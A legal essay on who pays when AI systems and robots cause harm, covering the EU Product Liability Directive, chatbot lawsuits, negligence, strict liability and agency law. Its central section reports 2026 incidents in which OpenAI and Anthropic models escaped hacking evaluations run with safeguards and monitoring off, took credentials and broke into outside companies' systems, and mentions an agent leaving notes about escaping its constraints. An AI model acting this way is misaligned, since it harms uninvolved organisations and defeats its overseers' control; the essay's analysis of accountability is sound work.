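European law will soon make it easier for the pedestrian to prove her case. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products put on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Older products stay under the old rules, but an old robot counts as newly marketed if a software update or continued learning substantially modifies it.

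The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), cited here in the text from shortly before signature, expressly treats software as a product. Its recitals, introductory notes that help courts interpret it, explain that this includes software accessed through the cloud and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. If the developer bought the robot's navigation model from another company, the pedestrian could therefore claim from both companies, and each could owe her the full amount.

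Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. The pedestrian does not have to propose a better design. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes, and a firm cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

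A court could decide that the public has a right to expect a robot not to veer into people, however good its average record, or that the public must tolerate a very low error rate. The directive does not settle this, although Article 7 provides that a product is not defective merely because somebody later sells a better one.

Articles 9 and 10 deal with the problem that arose after the Tallinn bus accident, where the robot's operator held the telemetry. Once the pedestrian presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective. It must presume the same if she shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction hurt her during ordinary use. A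 robot without legally required logging equipment would break such a rule.

Suppose the developer discloses everything, which amounts to millions of weights and several years of training records. The court must still presume a defect if the pedestrian shows that one is likely and faces excessive difficulty in proving it, especially because of technical complexity. A similar presumption is available for causation. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and she can establish the difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. The developer can rebut all these presumptions.

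### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Article 11 gives manufacturers several defences, including that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence would have suited the maker of Matthias's robot dog, which learned to gallop in its owner's home. But a manufacturer cannot use it if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, and software normally remains under that control for as long as the manufacturer can send updates.

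The directive also keeps the development risk defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time. The maker of the dog could argue that no known test would have revealed that this animal, in this house, would learn to run into a child. If the court agrees, the family gets nothing under the directive, even though the dog was defective and the child was hurt. This is Matthias's excuse again, but this time it defeats a claim for money. The recital about unexpected behaviour supports holding the manufacturer liable, but recitals cannot override the directive's articles.

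The defence is harder to prove than Matthias supposed. According to the recitals, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so it doesn't matter what the manufacturer knew. Better methods for inspecting neural networks should therefore narrow the defence. The recitals also refer to knowledge during the whole period the manufacturer controls the product. If later knowledge counts, the first child's accident makes the danger discoverable, and the manufacturer will find it much harder to use the defence against the second child's family.

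The result also depends on how the court describes the defect. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge applied the 1985 directive's version of the defence to patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the infection, but for much of the period no test could identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence did not apply, because the producers had known of the risk. By the same reasoning, a firm that knows its robots occasionally knock people down could not rely on the defence just because nobody could have predicted a particular collision.

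The outcome is less clear for a developer that expects its new model to do something dangerous but does not know what. The pedestrian could argue that this is a known risk, like infected blood. The developer could reply that the blood producers knew which disease to fear, and that suspecting a flaw is very different from being able to find it. If the developer is right, the defence leaves a gap in compensation for the kind of harm that most worried Matthias.

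Article 18 lets countries close that gap. They can keep existing rules that make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, or introduce new ones for specific types of product if the rules are proportionate and in the public interest. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany will keep it except for products of genetic engineering. Hungary limits it for medicines that patients have taken as instructed. The same undiscoverable defect in a robot could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

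Countries must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were behind schedule when Reed Smith counted, less than four months before the deadline:

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Completed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
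| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some of these countries may have adopted their laws since, because Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to do so in the autumn. Injured people generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until their country has put it into law.

### Chatbots, services and lost money

A robot is obviously a product, but a chatbot is less obviously one. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service that lets people converse with invented characters, and Google had close ties to the company. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued both companies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), she alleged that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him, and argued that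 the companies should be strictly liable for harm to minors from foreseeable use of their products.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, allowed the product claims to go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Conway was ruling on whether the case could proceed, and her decision does not bind other courts, so eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* goes too far when it says the litigation established that chatbot apps can be products.

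No jury considered the question. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this and several related cases on undisclosed terms, without admitting liability. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case.

Conway's distinction would be difficult to apply to a learned tendency. If training has made a chatbot inclined to agree with a distressed user, a court could see that inclination as a defect in the app or as an idea that the app expresses. European courts may face the same problem. The directive covers software and medically recognised psychological injury, but its recitals exclude information. Under the old directive, the EU's highest court held in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product just because its health column gave harmful advice about applying horseradish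 to the skin. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be software supplying information, and its manufacturer would no doubt argue that the exclusion for information applies.

The directive also does not cover services as such. If a contractor repairs the robot badly, the pedestrian needs some other claim against the contractor. But a digital service that the robot needs to work, such as a live feed of traffic data, counts as a component if the manufacturer has made it part of the product.

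The directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer publishes a navigation model and a robot's developer builds it into a product for sale, the developer is liable for the model's defects but the volunteer isn't. If a hobbyist downloads the model for a home-made robot that injures a neighbour, the neighbour may have nobody to sue under the directive.

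The directive's most important exclusion for AI agents is probably pure economic loss, such as profits lost because a service went down. The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for losses that follow from death, injury, or damage to property or data. It does not cover data used for professional purposes. American products liability generally excludes pure economic loss too. If the malicious code in the UK AI Security Institute's test had got into the open-source project and shut down companies that relied on it, those companies could not have recovered their losses under the directive.

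Even a claimant with a good case may be unable to afford to bring it. Florida requires expert testimony to prove a design defect, and the plaintiffs in *Benavides* needed experts on both the crash and how drivers use automation. The estate sued in April 2021, waited more than four years for a verdict and is now defending it on appeal. Such a suit can be worthwhile when a jury might award millions, but hardly when the injury is a broken wrist. The directive's presumptions should reduce the evidence a claimant needs, but someone still has to pay her lawyers while the developer contests those presumptions.

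The pedestrian also cannot use the directive against every firm that profits from the robot. The delivery firm runs a machine that someone else made, so it counts as a manufacturer only if it has substantially modified the robot or put its own brand on it. If the developer is bankrupt, a claim against the delivery firm will usually have to rest on other law.

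## Negligence and strict liability when nobody ordered the harm

If the pedestrian cannot bring a product claim against the delivery firm, she can still sue it for negligence. That claim doesn't depend on who made the robot or whether software is a product, but she has to prove that the firm was careless. This is harder when the robot did something nobody told it to do.

Two incidents disclosed in July 2026 are a harder test than the robot case. The machines were far more capable and harmed strangers, and the companies that ran them have published detailed accounts.

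### The July 2026 intrusions

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July and had spread through several groups of servers by the next day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, and added a week later that they had also used accounts on four other services.

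Accounts differ on when the attack began and how OpenAI discovered it. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack from 9 July, but according to OpenAI's chronology, the agents had by then reached only an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company. OpenAI first said its own security team had discovered the activity. Its later account describes an internal alert on 19 July, which staff connected to Hugging Face's announcement the next day. By that account, OpenAI took more than a week to learn what its agents had done.

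OpenAI disabled the classifiers that stop its public models from doing high-risk hacking, to measure the most the models could do. It also ran them without the system prompts and automated review that restrain customers' agents. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning did not cover these evaluations.

Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises in an environment supplied by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did. In the most serious incident, a model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model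 took a security company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Anthropic had also left off the classifiers and monitoring it uses for public models. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed anything.

### A duty to strangers

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, so it would first have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. American courts generally hold that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care towards the people it endangers, including strangers, which is why the delivery firm owes a duty to pedestrians. Physical harm includes damage to property, though it is unclear whether copying data counts as property damage.

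People usually have no duty to control what others do, and OpenAI could object on that ground, but courts make exceptions for someone in charge of a dangerous party. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), seven young offenders on a training trip to an island slipped away at night, allegedly while their supervisors were in bed, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, since the boys were likely to take a boat if they escaped. OpenAI had more control over its models than the supervisors had over the boys, because it had trained the models, chosen their task and built the environment meant to contain them.

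Lawyers at HSF Kramer, an international law firm, likewise expect familiar principles of duty, breach and causation to apply to the companies involved with an AI agent. They think criminal hacking laws will be harder to apply, because those laws depend on what a person knew and intended.

### Whether the testing was careless

*When AI Becomes The Hacker* (Zick, 2026) suggests that OpenAI's decision to disable safety classifiers in a poorly contained environment begins to look like a failure of reasonable care, but disabling the classifiers was probably not negligent in itself. A lab cannot measure how well a model hacks if a filter blocks every attempt, and the UK AI Security Institute described switching such filters off as common practice.

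The missing monitors are harder to defend. A monitor that alerts a person doesn't interfere with measuring what a model can do, and OpenAI was already using such monitors on many training runs. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Since precautions rarely remove a risk completely, P is better read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. Suppose monitoring an evaluation costs $50,000 and lowers the chance of a $5 million intrusion from 3% to 1%. The expected saving is $100,000, so skipping the monitoring is careless, though it would not be if monitoring cost $200,000. Courts seldom have such figures, and before July nobody could have estimated the probability with much confidence.

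OpenAI's best defence is that it had tested the environment and that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws, which can happen even to a careful lab. But in late May an internal team had already seen some agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, after which security staff repaired the affected software and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. The leaders who handled the outage had not understood the significance of what the internal team had seen, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

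Hugging Face would not have to find one employee who understood all this. Courts generally attribute to a company what its staff learn in doing their jobs, so a failure to pass on a warning can count as carelessness by the company even if each person's lapse was small. This avoids much of the problem of many hands, at least in deciding who pays.

Anthropic made a more ordinary mistake. Nobody had checked that the environment was closed, so its models did not have to defeat any containment. Anthropic says that measures such as checking every route to the internet and watching the logs in real time could have prevented the intrusions or made them less likely. Neither measure seems too burdensome. Irregular might also be liable, because both companies missed the misconfiguration.

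Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, which draws on an interview with the law professor Ryan Calo, notes that norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging. A jury might therefore have no accepted standard for judging a lab's conduct.

But courts don't have to wait for an industry to agree on a standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios for this, but Hand, who also decided this case, held the owners liable because an industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Common practice among AI labs is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but not proof. A company's practice elsewhere also matters, and OpenAI's monitors show what precautions it was able to take.

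OpenAI has since required monitoring in evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. American courts generally won't let a claimant use later improvements like these to prove earlier negligence, because firms might otherwise be afraid to make them. But another lab that had read about these measures and ignored them could hardly claim that nobody knew what care required. Calo thinks negligence law can push AI companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

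### Foreseeing the type of harm

In negligence cases, courts ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact way it came about was. A defendant can therefore be liable even if, as Matthias argued, nobody can predict what a learning machine will do.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp into the tent, it fell into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Although the explosion was unforeseeable, the House of Lords allowed his claim because it was foreseeable that a child could burn himself on a lamp.

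Similarly, OpenAI could have known that models told to hack, with their safeguards off, might break into somebody's computers if they reached the internet, even though it could not have known that its agents would pick Hugging Face or how they would get in. The delivery firm has an even weaker defence, because it could expect one of its robots to hit somebody eventually. Matthias's excuse therefore does not defeat a negligence claim.

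The argument that harm was unforeseeable works better when the type of harm is new. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slid into a vat of molten liquid. A minute or two later, a chemical reaction that nobody then knew about made the liquid erupt, burning a worker. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim, even though a careful employer might have worried about a splash. The decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, since both victims suffered burns, and the result in such cases depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the harm. A developer that expects its next model to do something dangerous, but has no idea what, could escape liability if the model causes a kind of harm that no one had imagined.

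The intrusions were of a known type. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It quotes current and former employees who see a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues had written to OpenAI that it was "on notice of the risks". They cited press reports that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests and that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about escaping OpenAI's constraints.

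Published warnings show that OpenAI knew about this type of harm, but they don't amount to an admission that its own systems were about to cause it. The observations in late May are much stronger evidence, because they concerned the same infrastructure and the same kind of failure. Of the 80 losses of control, only those that happened before the intrusion help prove foresight.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report came too late to show what either company foresaw in July, but the employees' doubts could be important evidence after the next incident, especially if they had told their managers. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote after Anthropic's disclosure that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Every lab that tests such models now has the warning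 that OpenAI could say it lacked in early May.

### Cause and loss

Hugging Face would also have to prove that the intrusion would probably not have happened if OpenAI had taken the precaution it carelessly left out. OpenAI's own findings would help, because they show that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that it has improved its monitors since July, using what it learned from the incident, and that an alert prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it. But the security team would have had more than a day to act.

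OpenAI also found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This seems to be even stronger evidence of causation, since a precaution that prevents 99 in 100 intrusions would very probably have prevented this one. But the claimant must also show that omitting the precaution was careless, and a lab might reasonably leave it out when testing its models' full abilities.

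The pedestrian could get nothing, because the longer trial that the developer carelessly skipped had exactly a 50% chance of preventing her injury, which is not more likely than not. If the trial would have found 60% of dangerous faults instead of half, she would get full compensation. A developer that skips a precaution that usually fails can therefore avoid paying anyone, even though the precaution would have spared some of the people its robots hurt.

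Defendants might also argue that the agents' own choices broke the chain of causation. The young offenders in *Dorset Yacht* made choices too, but their supervisors' job was to guard against those choices. California has also barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. A better argument would be that the victim's own security was poor, since Anthropic says its models used only basic methods. A court that held the victim 20% responsible would usually reduce the damages by 20%.

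Loss might be the hardest element for Hugging Face to establish. An intrusion like this mostly costs money, because staff have to investigate it, replace credentials and contact anyone affected. American courts generally reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak from a storage site drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles, and local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court rejected the businesses' claims because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage, and because it saw no sensible way to decide which of the many people who had lost money should be compensated.

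Hugging Face has a better case than those businesses because the agents entered its own systems, so it could argue that they damaged its property. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), which concerned unwanted emails and a different tort, the same court held that using a company's computers without permission did not create liability if the use neither damaged them nor impaired their operation. A court that took the same approach to negligence would consider whether the agents damaged or impaired the systems, as well as what they read. Suppose a similar attack cost a platform $2 million in repairs and its customers $5 million in lost sales. The platform might recover the $2 million, but its customers would probably recover nothing, however careless the lab had been.

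### Proof when nobody can explain the model

A claimant in negligence does not have to explain why a model acted as it did, because negligence concerns the conduct of people. A court can decide that a company should have been monitoring its AI agents even if the court does not understand the model's weights.

Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, an inference lawyers call *res ipsa loquitur*. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's upper window onto a passer-by, who could not say how it had happened. The court let him rely on the fall as evidence because barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. The inference usually requires that the defendant controlled the thing that caused the harm and that the claimant did not cause the accident. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, gives the example of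 an autonomous vehicle that runs a red light, where a court could infer fault without examining the underlying data.

This would have helped the bus passengers in Tallinn, where the delivery robot also ran a red light, because Starship would have had a strong reason to produce its telemetry. But like the inference of a defect, it is weaker if carefully built robots sometimes make the same mistake.

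By the same reasoning, negligence is easier to infer from one of the two July disclosures than from the other. An open internet connection in a supposedly closed environment suggests that somebody failed to check it. Negligence is harder to infer when a system escapes through an unknown flaw, so Hugging Face would need the history of warnings to support its case.

Much of that history is in OpenAI's files. HSF Kramer predicts that such disputes will depend on records of which safeguards were in place and why. A claimant can demand these records once a lawsuit has begun, but that can be slow and expensive. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, a small company without subpoena powers would find it even harder to judge whether it had a case worth bringing.

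### The directive that Europe withdrew

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make this kind of proof easier. It would have covered fault-based claims, alongside the new rules for defective products. Each country's law would still have determined who owed a duty and which losses counted. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement.

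The main presumption was that the delivery firm's breach of duty had influenced the robot's behaviour. To rely on it, the pedestrian would have had to prove that the firm had breached a duty of care meant to prevent collisions, that the robot's behaviour had injured her, and that the breach had probably influenced that behaviour. The firm could then have rebutted the presumption by proving otherwise. For AI systems outside the EU's high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought this causal link excessively difficult to prove. For high-risk systems, courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence and presumed a breach if the companies refused.

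These rules would have left the pedestrian to prove the firm's carelessness in most cases. They would have helped most when a victim could prove a company's carelessness but not that it had affected the model. They might also have helped businesses, which cannot claim under the new product directive. Hugging Face would probably have gained little, because an internal research model is unlikely to count as high-risk and OpenAI has itself published much of the evidence on causation. European claimants must now rely on national rules of proof unless they can bring a product claim.

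### Abnormally dangerous activities

A claimant would not need to prove carelessness if a court treated the activity as abnormally dangerous. The rule goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had hired apparently competent contractors and had not been careless himself. The House of Lords still made him pay, because he had brought onto his land something likely to do harm if it escaped.

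An escaped model might not meet the current American test for strict liability. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Few organisations test the hacking abilities of the most advanced models with the safeguards off, so such tests probably meet the second requirement. The first is harder to meet, partly because stealing data isn't usually physical harm. An attack that shut down a hospital would be a stronger case.

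The evidence that OpenAI was careless would also count against strict liability. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to the company that shipped it, because ordinary care would have prevented the leak and negligence law was enough to encourage that care. The same reasoning applies if monitoring would have stopped OpenAI's agents. A lab that argues no reasonable precaution could have contained its models strengthens its defence against negligence but helps to prove that its testing is abnormally dangerous.

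Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. That prediction is probably right, but usefulness is a weak argument against strict liability. Blasting is useful too, and American courts have long made careful blasters pay for the damage they do. Strict liability lets an activity continue but makes those who profit from it pay for its accidents. The delivery robot is still a poor candidate, because its risks are modest and, the more robots a city allows, the easier it becomes to argue that they are in common use.

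### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Animals learn and sometimes surprise their owners, so judges dealt with something like Matthias's problem long before there were computers. At common law, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the injuries it causes. The owner of a domestic animal is strictly liable if she knew, or had reason to know, that it had an unusually dangerous tendency. California and many other states, by statute, make owners liable even for a dog's first bite. None of these rules requires anyone to have predicted the particular attack.

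By analogy, a developer would be strictly liable once it had reason to know that its model tended to break out of test environments. OpenAI arguably had reason to know this by late May. But these rules cover animals and physical injury, and a court would have to extend them considerably to reach software that copied data.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard propose a broader use of the analogy with animals. They borrow from medieval English animal law to classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them (described in Farrar 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

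| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody can answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: software that drives a car or prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

Liability for autonomous systems can be compared to how people deal with different animals. Owners of Pomeranians have to correct mistakes and compensate anyone harmed. Pit bulls need closer regulation, but they also have owners who can be liable. People mostly tolerate foxes, although in the AI equivalent, someone who releases a malicious model, or is extremely careless in releasing one, could still be liable. Medieval communities tried to get rid of wolves.

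The scheme usefully separates two concerns. A dangerous system with a solvent owner calls for strict rules, while a system with no owner leaves a victim with nobody to sue even if the rules are perfect. The Hugging Face intrusion fits the pit bull scenario better than the wolf scenario, where Farrar places it. OpenAI had built the models, was running them on its own computers, and later deactivated and encrypted the prototype mainly responsible. It lost control of them for a time but remained answerable for them. A company should not be able to make its model ownerless by letting it escape, just as the owner of a tiger generally remains liable for the people it mauls after getting out.

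### Suits and inquiries so far

The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August asked it to preserve evidence and stop such evaluations until it could show that it could run them safely. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena and an investigation under the state's consumer-protection laws.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November without pleading negligence. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. The state therefore does not have to prove what Hugging Face lost. It wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesperson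 replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That reply would be risky in a negligence case, because a careful lab ought to foresee a danger that every major lab has identified.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, before the intrusion, over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. The claims include negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. That case may test these doctrines sooner than California's, though on very different facts. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

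California is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead counted each user OpenAI allegedly misled about safety, the penalties could be enormous. Either way, the money would go to public authorities, not to Hugging Face.

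## Treating the system's acts as its owner's or maker's

If a courier employed by the delivery firm had run into the pedestrian, the firm would owe her the full $1 million once she proved that he was careless and was at work. This would be true even if the firm had trained him well and had done nothing wrong itself. This is vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for wrongs another commits while acting for it. If courts extended it to robots, she would not have to argue about alternative designs and missing precautions.

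### Principals, agents and scope

In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. A contract that the agent has authority to sign binds the principal. If the agent is an employee who carelessly injures someone at work, the employer has to pay. People who hire an independent contractor usually don't have to pay for the contractor's carelessness, because they don't control how the contractor works. Similarly, the customer who ordered dinner would not be liable for the courier's collision, because she chose the address but had no control over how he rode.

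Two firms can share control, as in *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), where a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured a man. The hirers told the driver which cargo to move, and the contract even described him as their employee. The House of Lords still held the harbour authority liable, because it controlled how he worked the crane. A developer that keeps control of its robots' software is much like the harbour authority, while a delivery firm that only picks the routes resembles the hirers.

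Employers are liable only for what employees do within the scope of their employment. A courier who speeds to finish his round is acting within that scope, even if the firm has forbidden speeding. If he takes the firm's van to visit a friend, he is probably outside it. Employees who act against their employer are a harder case. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor with a grudge against the company posted the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held that the company was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a vendetta rather than the company's business.

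Some American courts define the scope of employment more broadly. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock and flooded part of it. He was not serving the government, but Judge Henry Friendly held it liable because damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of keeping a crew there.

Vicarious liability normally requires an agent who has committed a wrong, since the employer pays for that wrong. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of legal slides, points out that under the Restatement (Third) of Agency an agent must be a person with legal capacity, and that nobody can sue an AI system. But an employer can be liable even when the agent can't be sued. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a woman fell through a trapdoor that her husband had carelessly left open at the pub where they both worked.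 Wives could not sue their husbands for this at the time, but she could still recover from their employer. The bigger obstacle is that a robot can't be careless as her husband was, because carelessness means falling short of a duty of care, and a robot owes no duties to anyone.

A court could get around this by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a wrong. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison in *Law-Following AI*, warning that AI agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if humans did them. Under this test, the delivery firm would pay if its robot veered across an empty pavement, since a courier who did that would be careless, but not if a child ran out too suddenly for any courier to stop.

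Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call comparisons between robots and human couriers an anthropomorphic mistake. That is a good objection to blaming the robot, but here the comparison is used only to decide who pays for an injury. Treating the robot like a courier would also cover the rare errors of a trained model, for which victims may get nothing under products liability. Nor would it be harsh on the firm. Suppose couriers injure four people in every million trips, three of them through carelessness, and robots injure one. The firm would pay for the three careless injuries if it used couriers and for at most one injury if it used robots.

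### Ayres and Balkin on risky agents

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, note that many legal rules depend on what someone intended, but today's AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do. A company might therefore escape such a rule by using a program in place of an employee. They propose treating the program as a risky agent, and the people and companies that use it as its principals. The law could then presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or hold the principals to an objective standard, such as reasonable care, regardless of what anyone intended.

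Both techniques are old. In tort law, if someone knows that his act is substantially certain to injure another person, he is treated as having intended the injury. Courts interpret contracts by what a reasonable person would take the parties to mean. Connecticut law already provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew of their actions or reviewed the terms.

Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires proof of a person's actual state of mind. An American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without that rule, people might be afraid to criticise politicians. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give a program the same protection, because it has no liberty to protect and feels no fear. But a company that risks paying for every false sentence about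 a politician may make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians at all, and readers would lose true information along with the false. Ayres and Balkin mention listeners' interests but dismiss them rather quickly.

Their proposal also has an internal tension. They hold that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI. Yet when a chatbot attributes invented crimes to someone, they reject the comparison with a careless journalist. They instead compare the chatbot to a defectively designed product, and would make its designers liable if they were negligent in designing or training it. If a news site let a well-designed chatbot answer readers directly, and it invented a conviction that one phone call would have ruled out, the site might owe nothing, even though it would have had to pay if a reporter had carelessly made the same claim without calling.

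### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts have begun to decide to whom they should attribute an AI system's acts, but mostly without using vicarious liability. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

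In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal said the airline was in effect arguing that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) generalizes from such rulings, arguing that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them, and that a company should answer for a chatbot's summaries or contracts as it would for those of human staff.

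The tribunal did not adopt that rule, though it may be a good one. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. This was ordinary negligence, so an airline that had taken reasonable care might have won. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

### Workday's screening software

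Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday objected that it was not the employer. But federal discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the case to continue. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday part of a traditional employer's job, rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

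PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes the theory as treating the screening tool as the employers' agent. More exactly, the possible agent was Workday, which can be an agent because it is a company, so the court did not need to decide whether software can be one. The software's function still mattered, because a company that sells spreadsheets does not become an agent of every employer who uses one to sort candidates.

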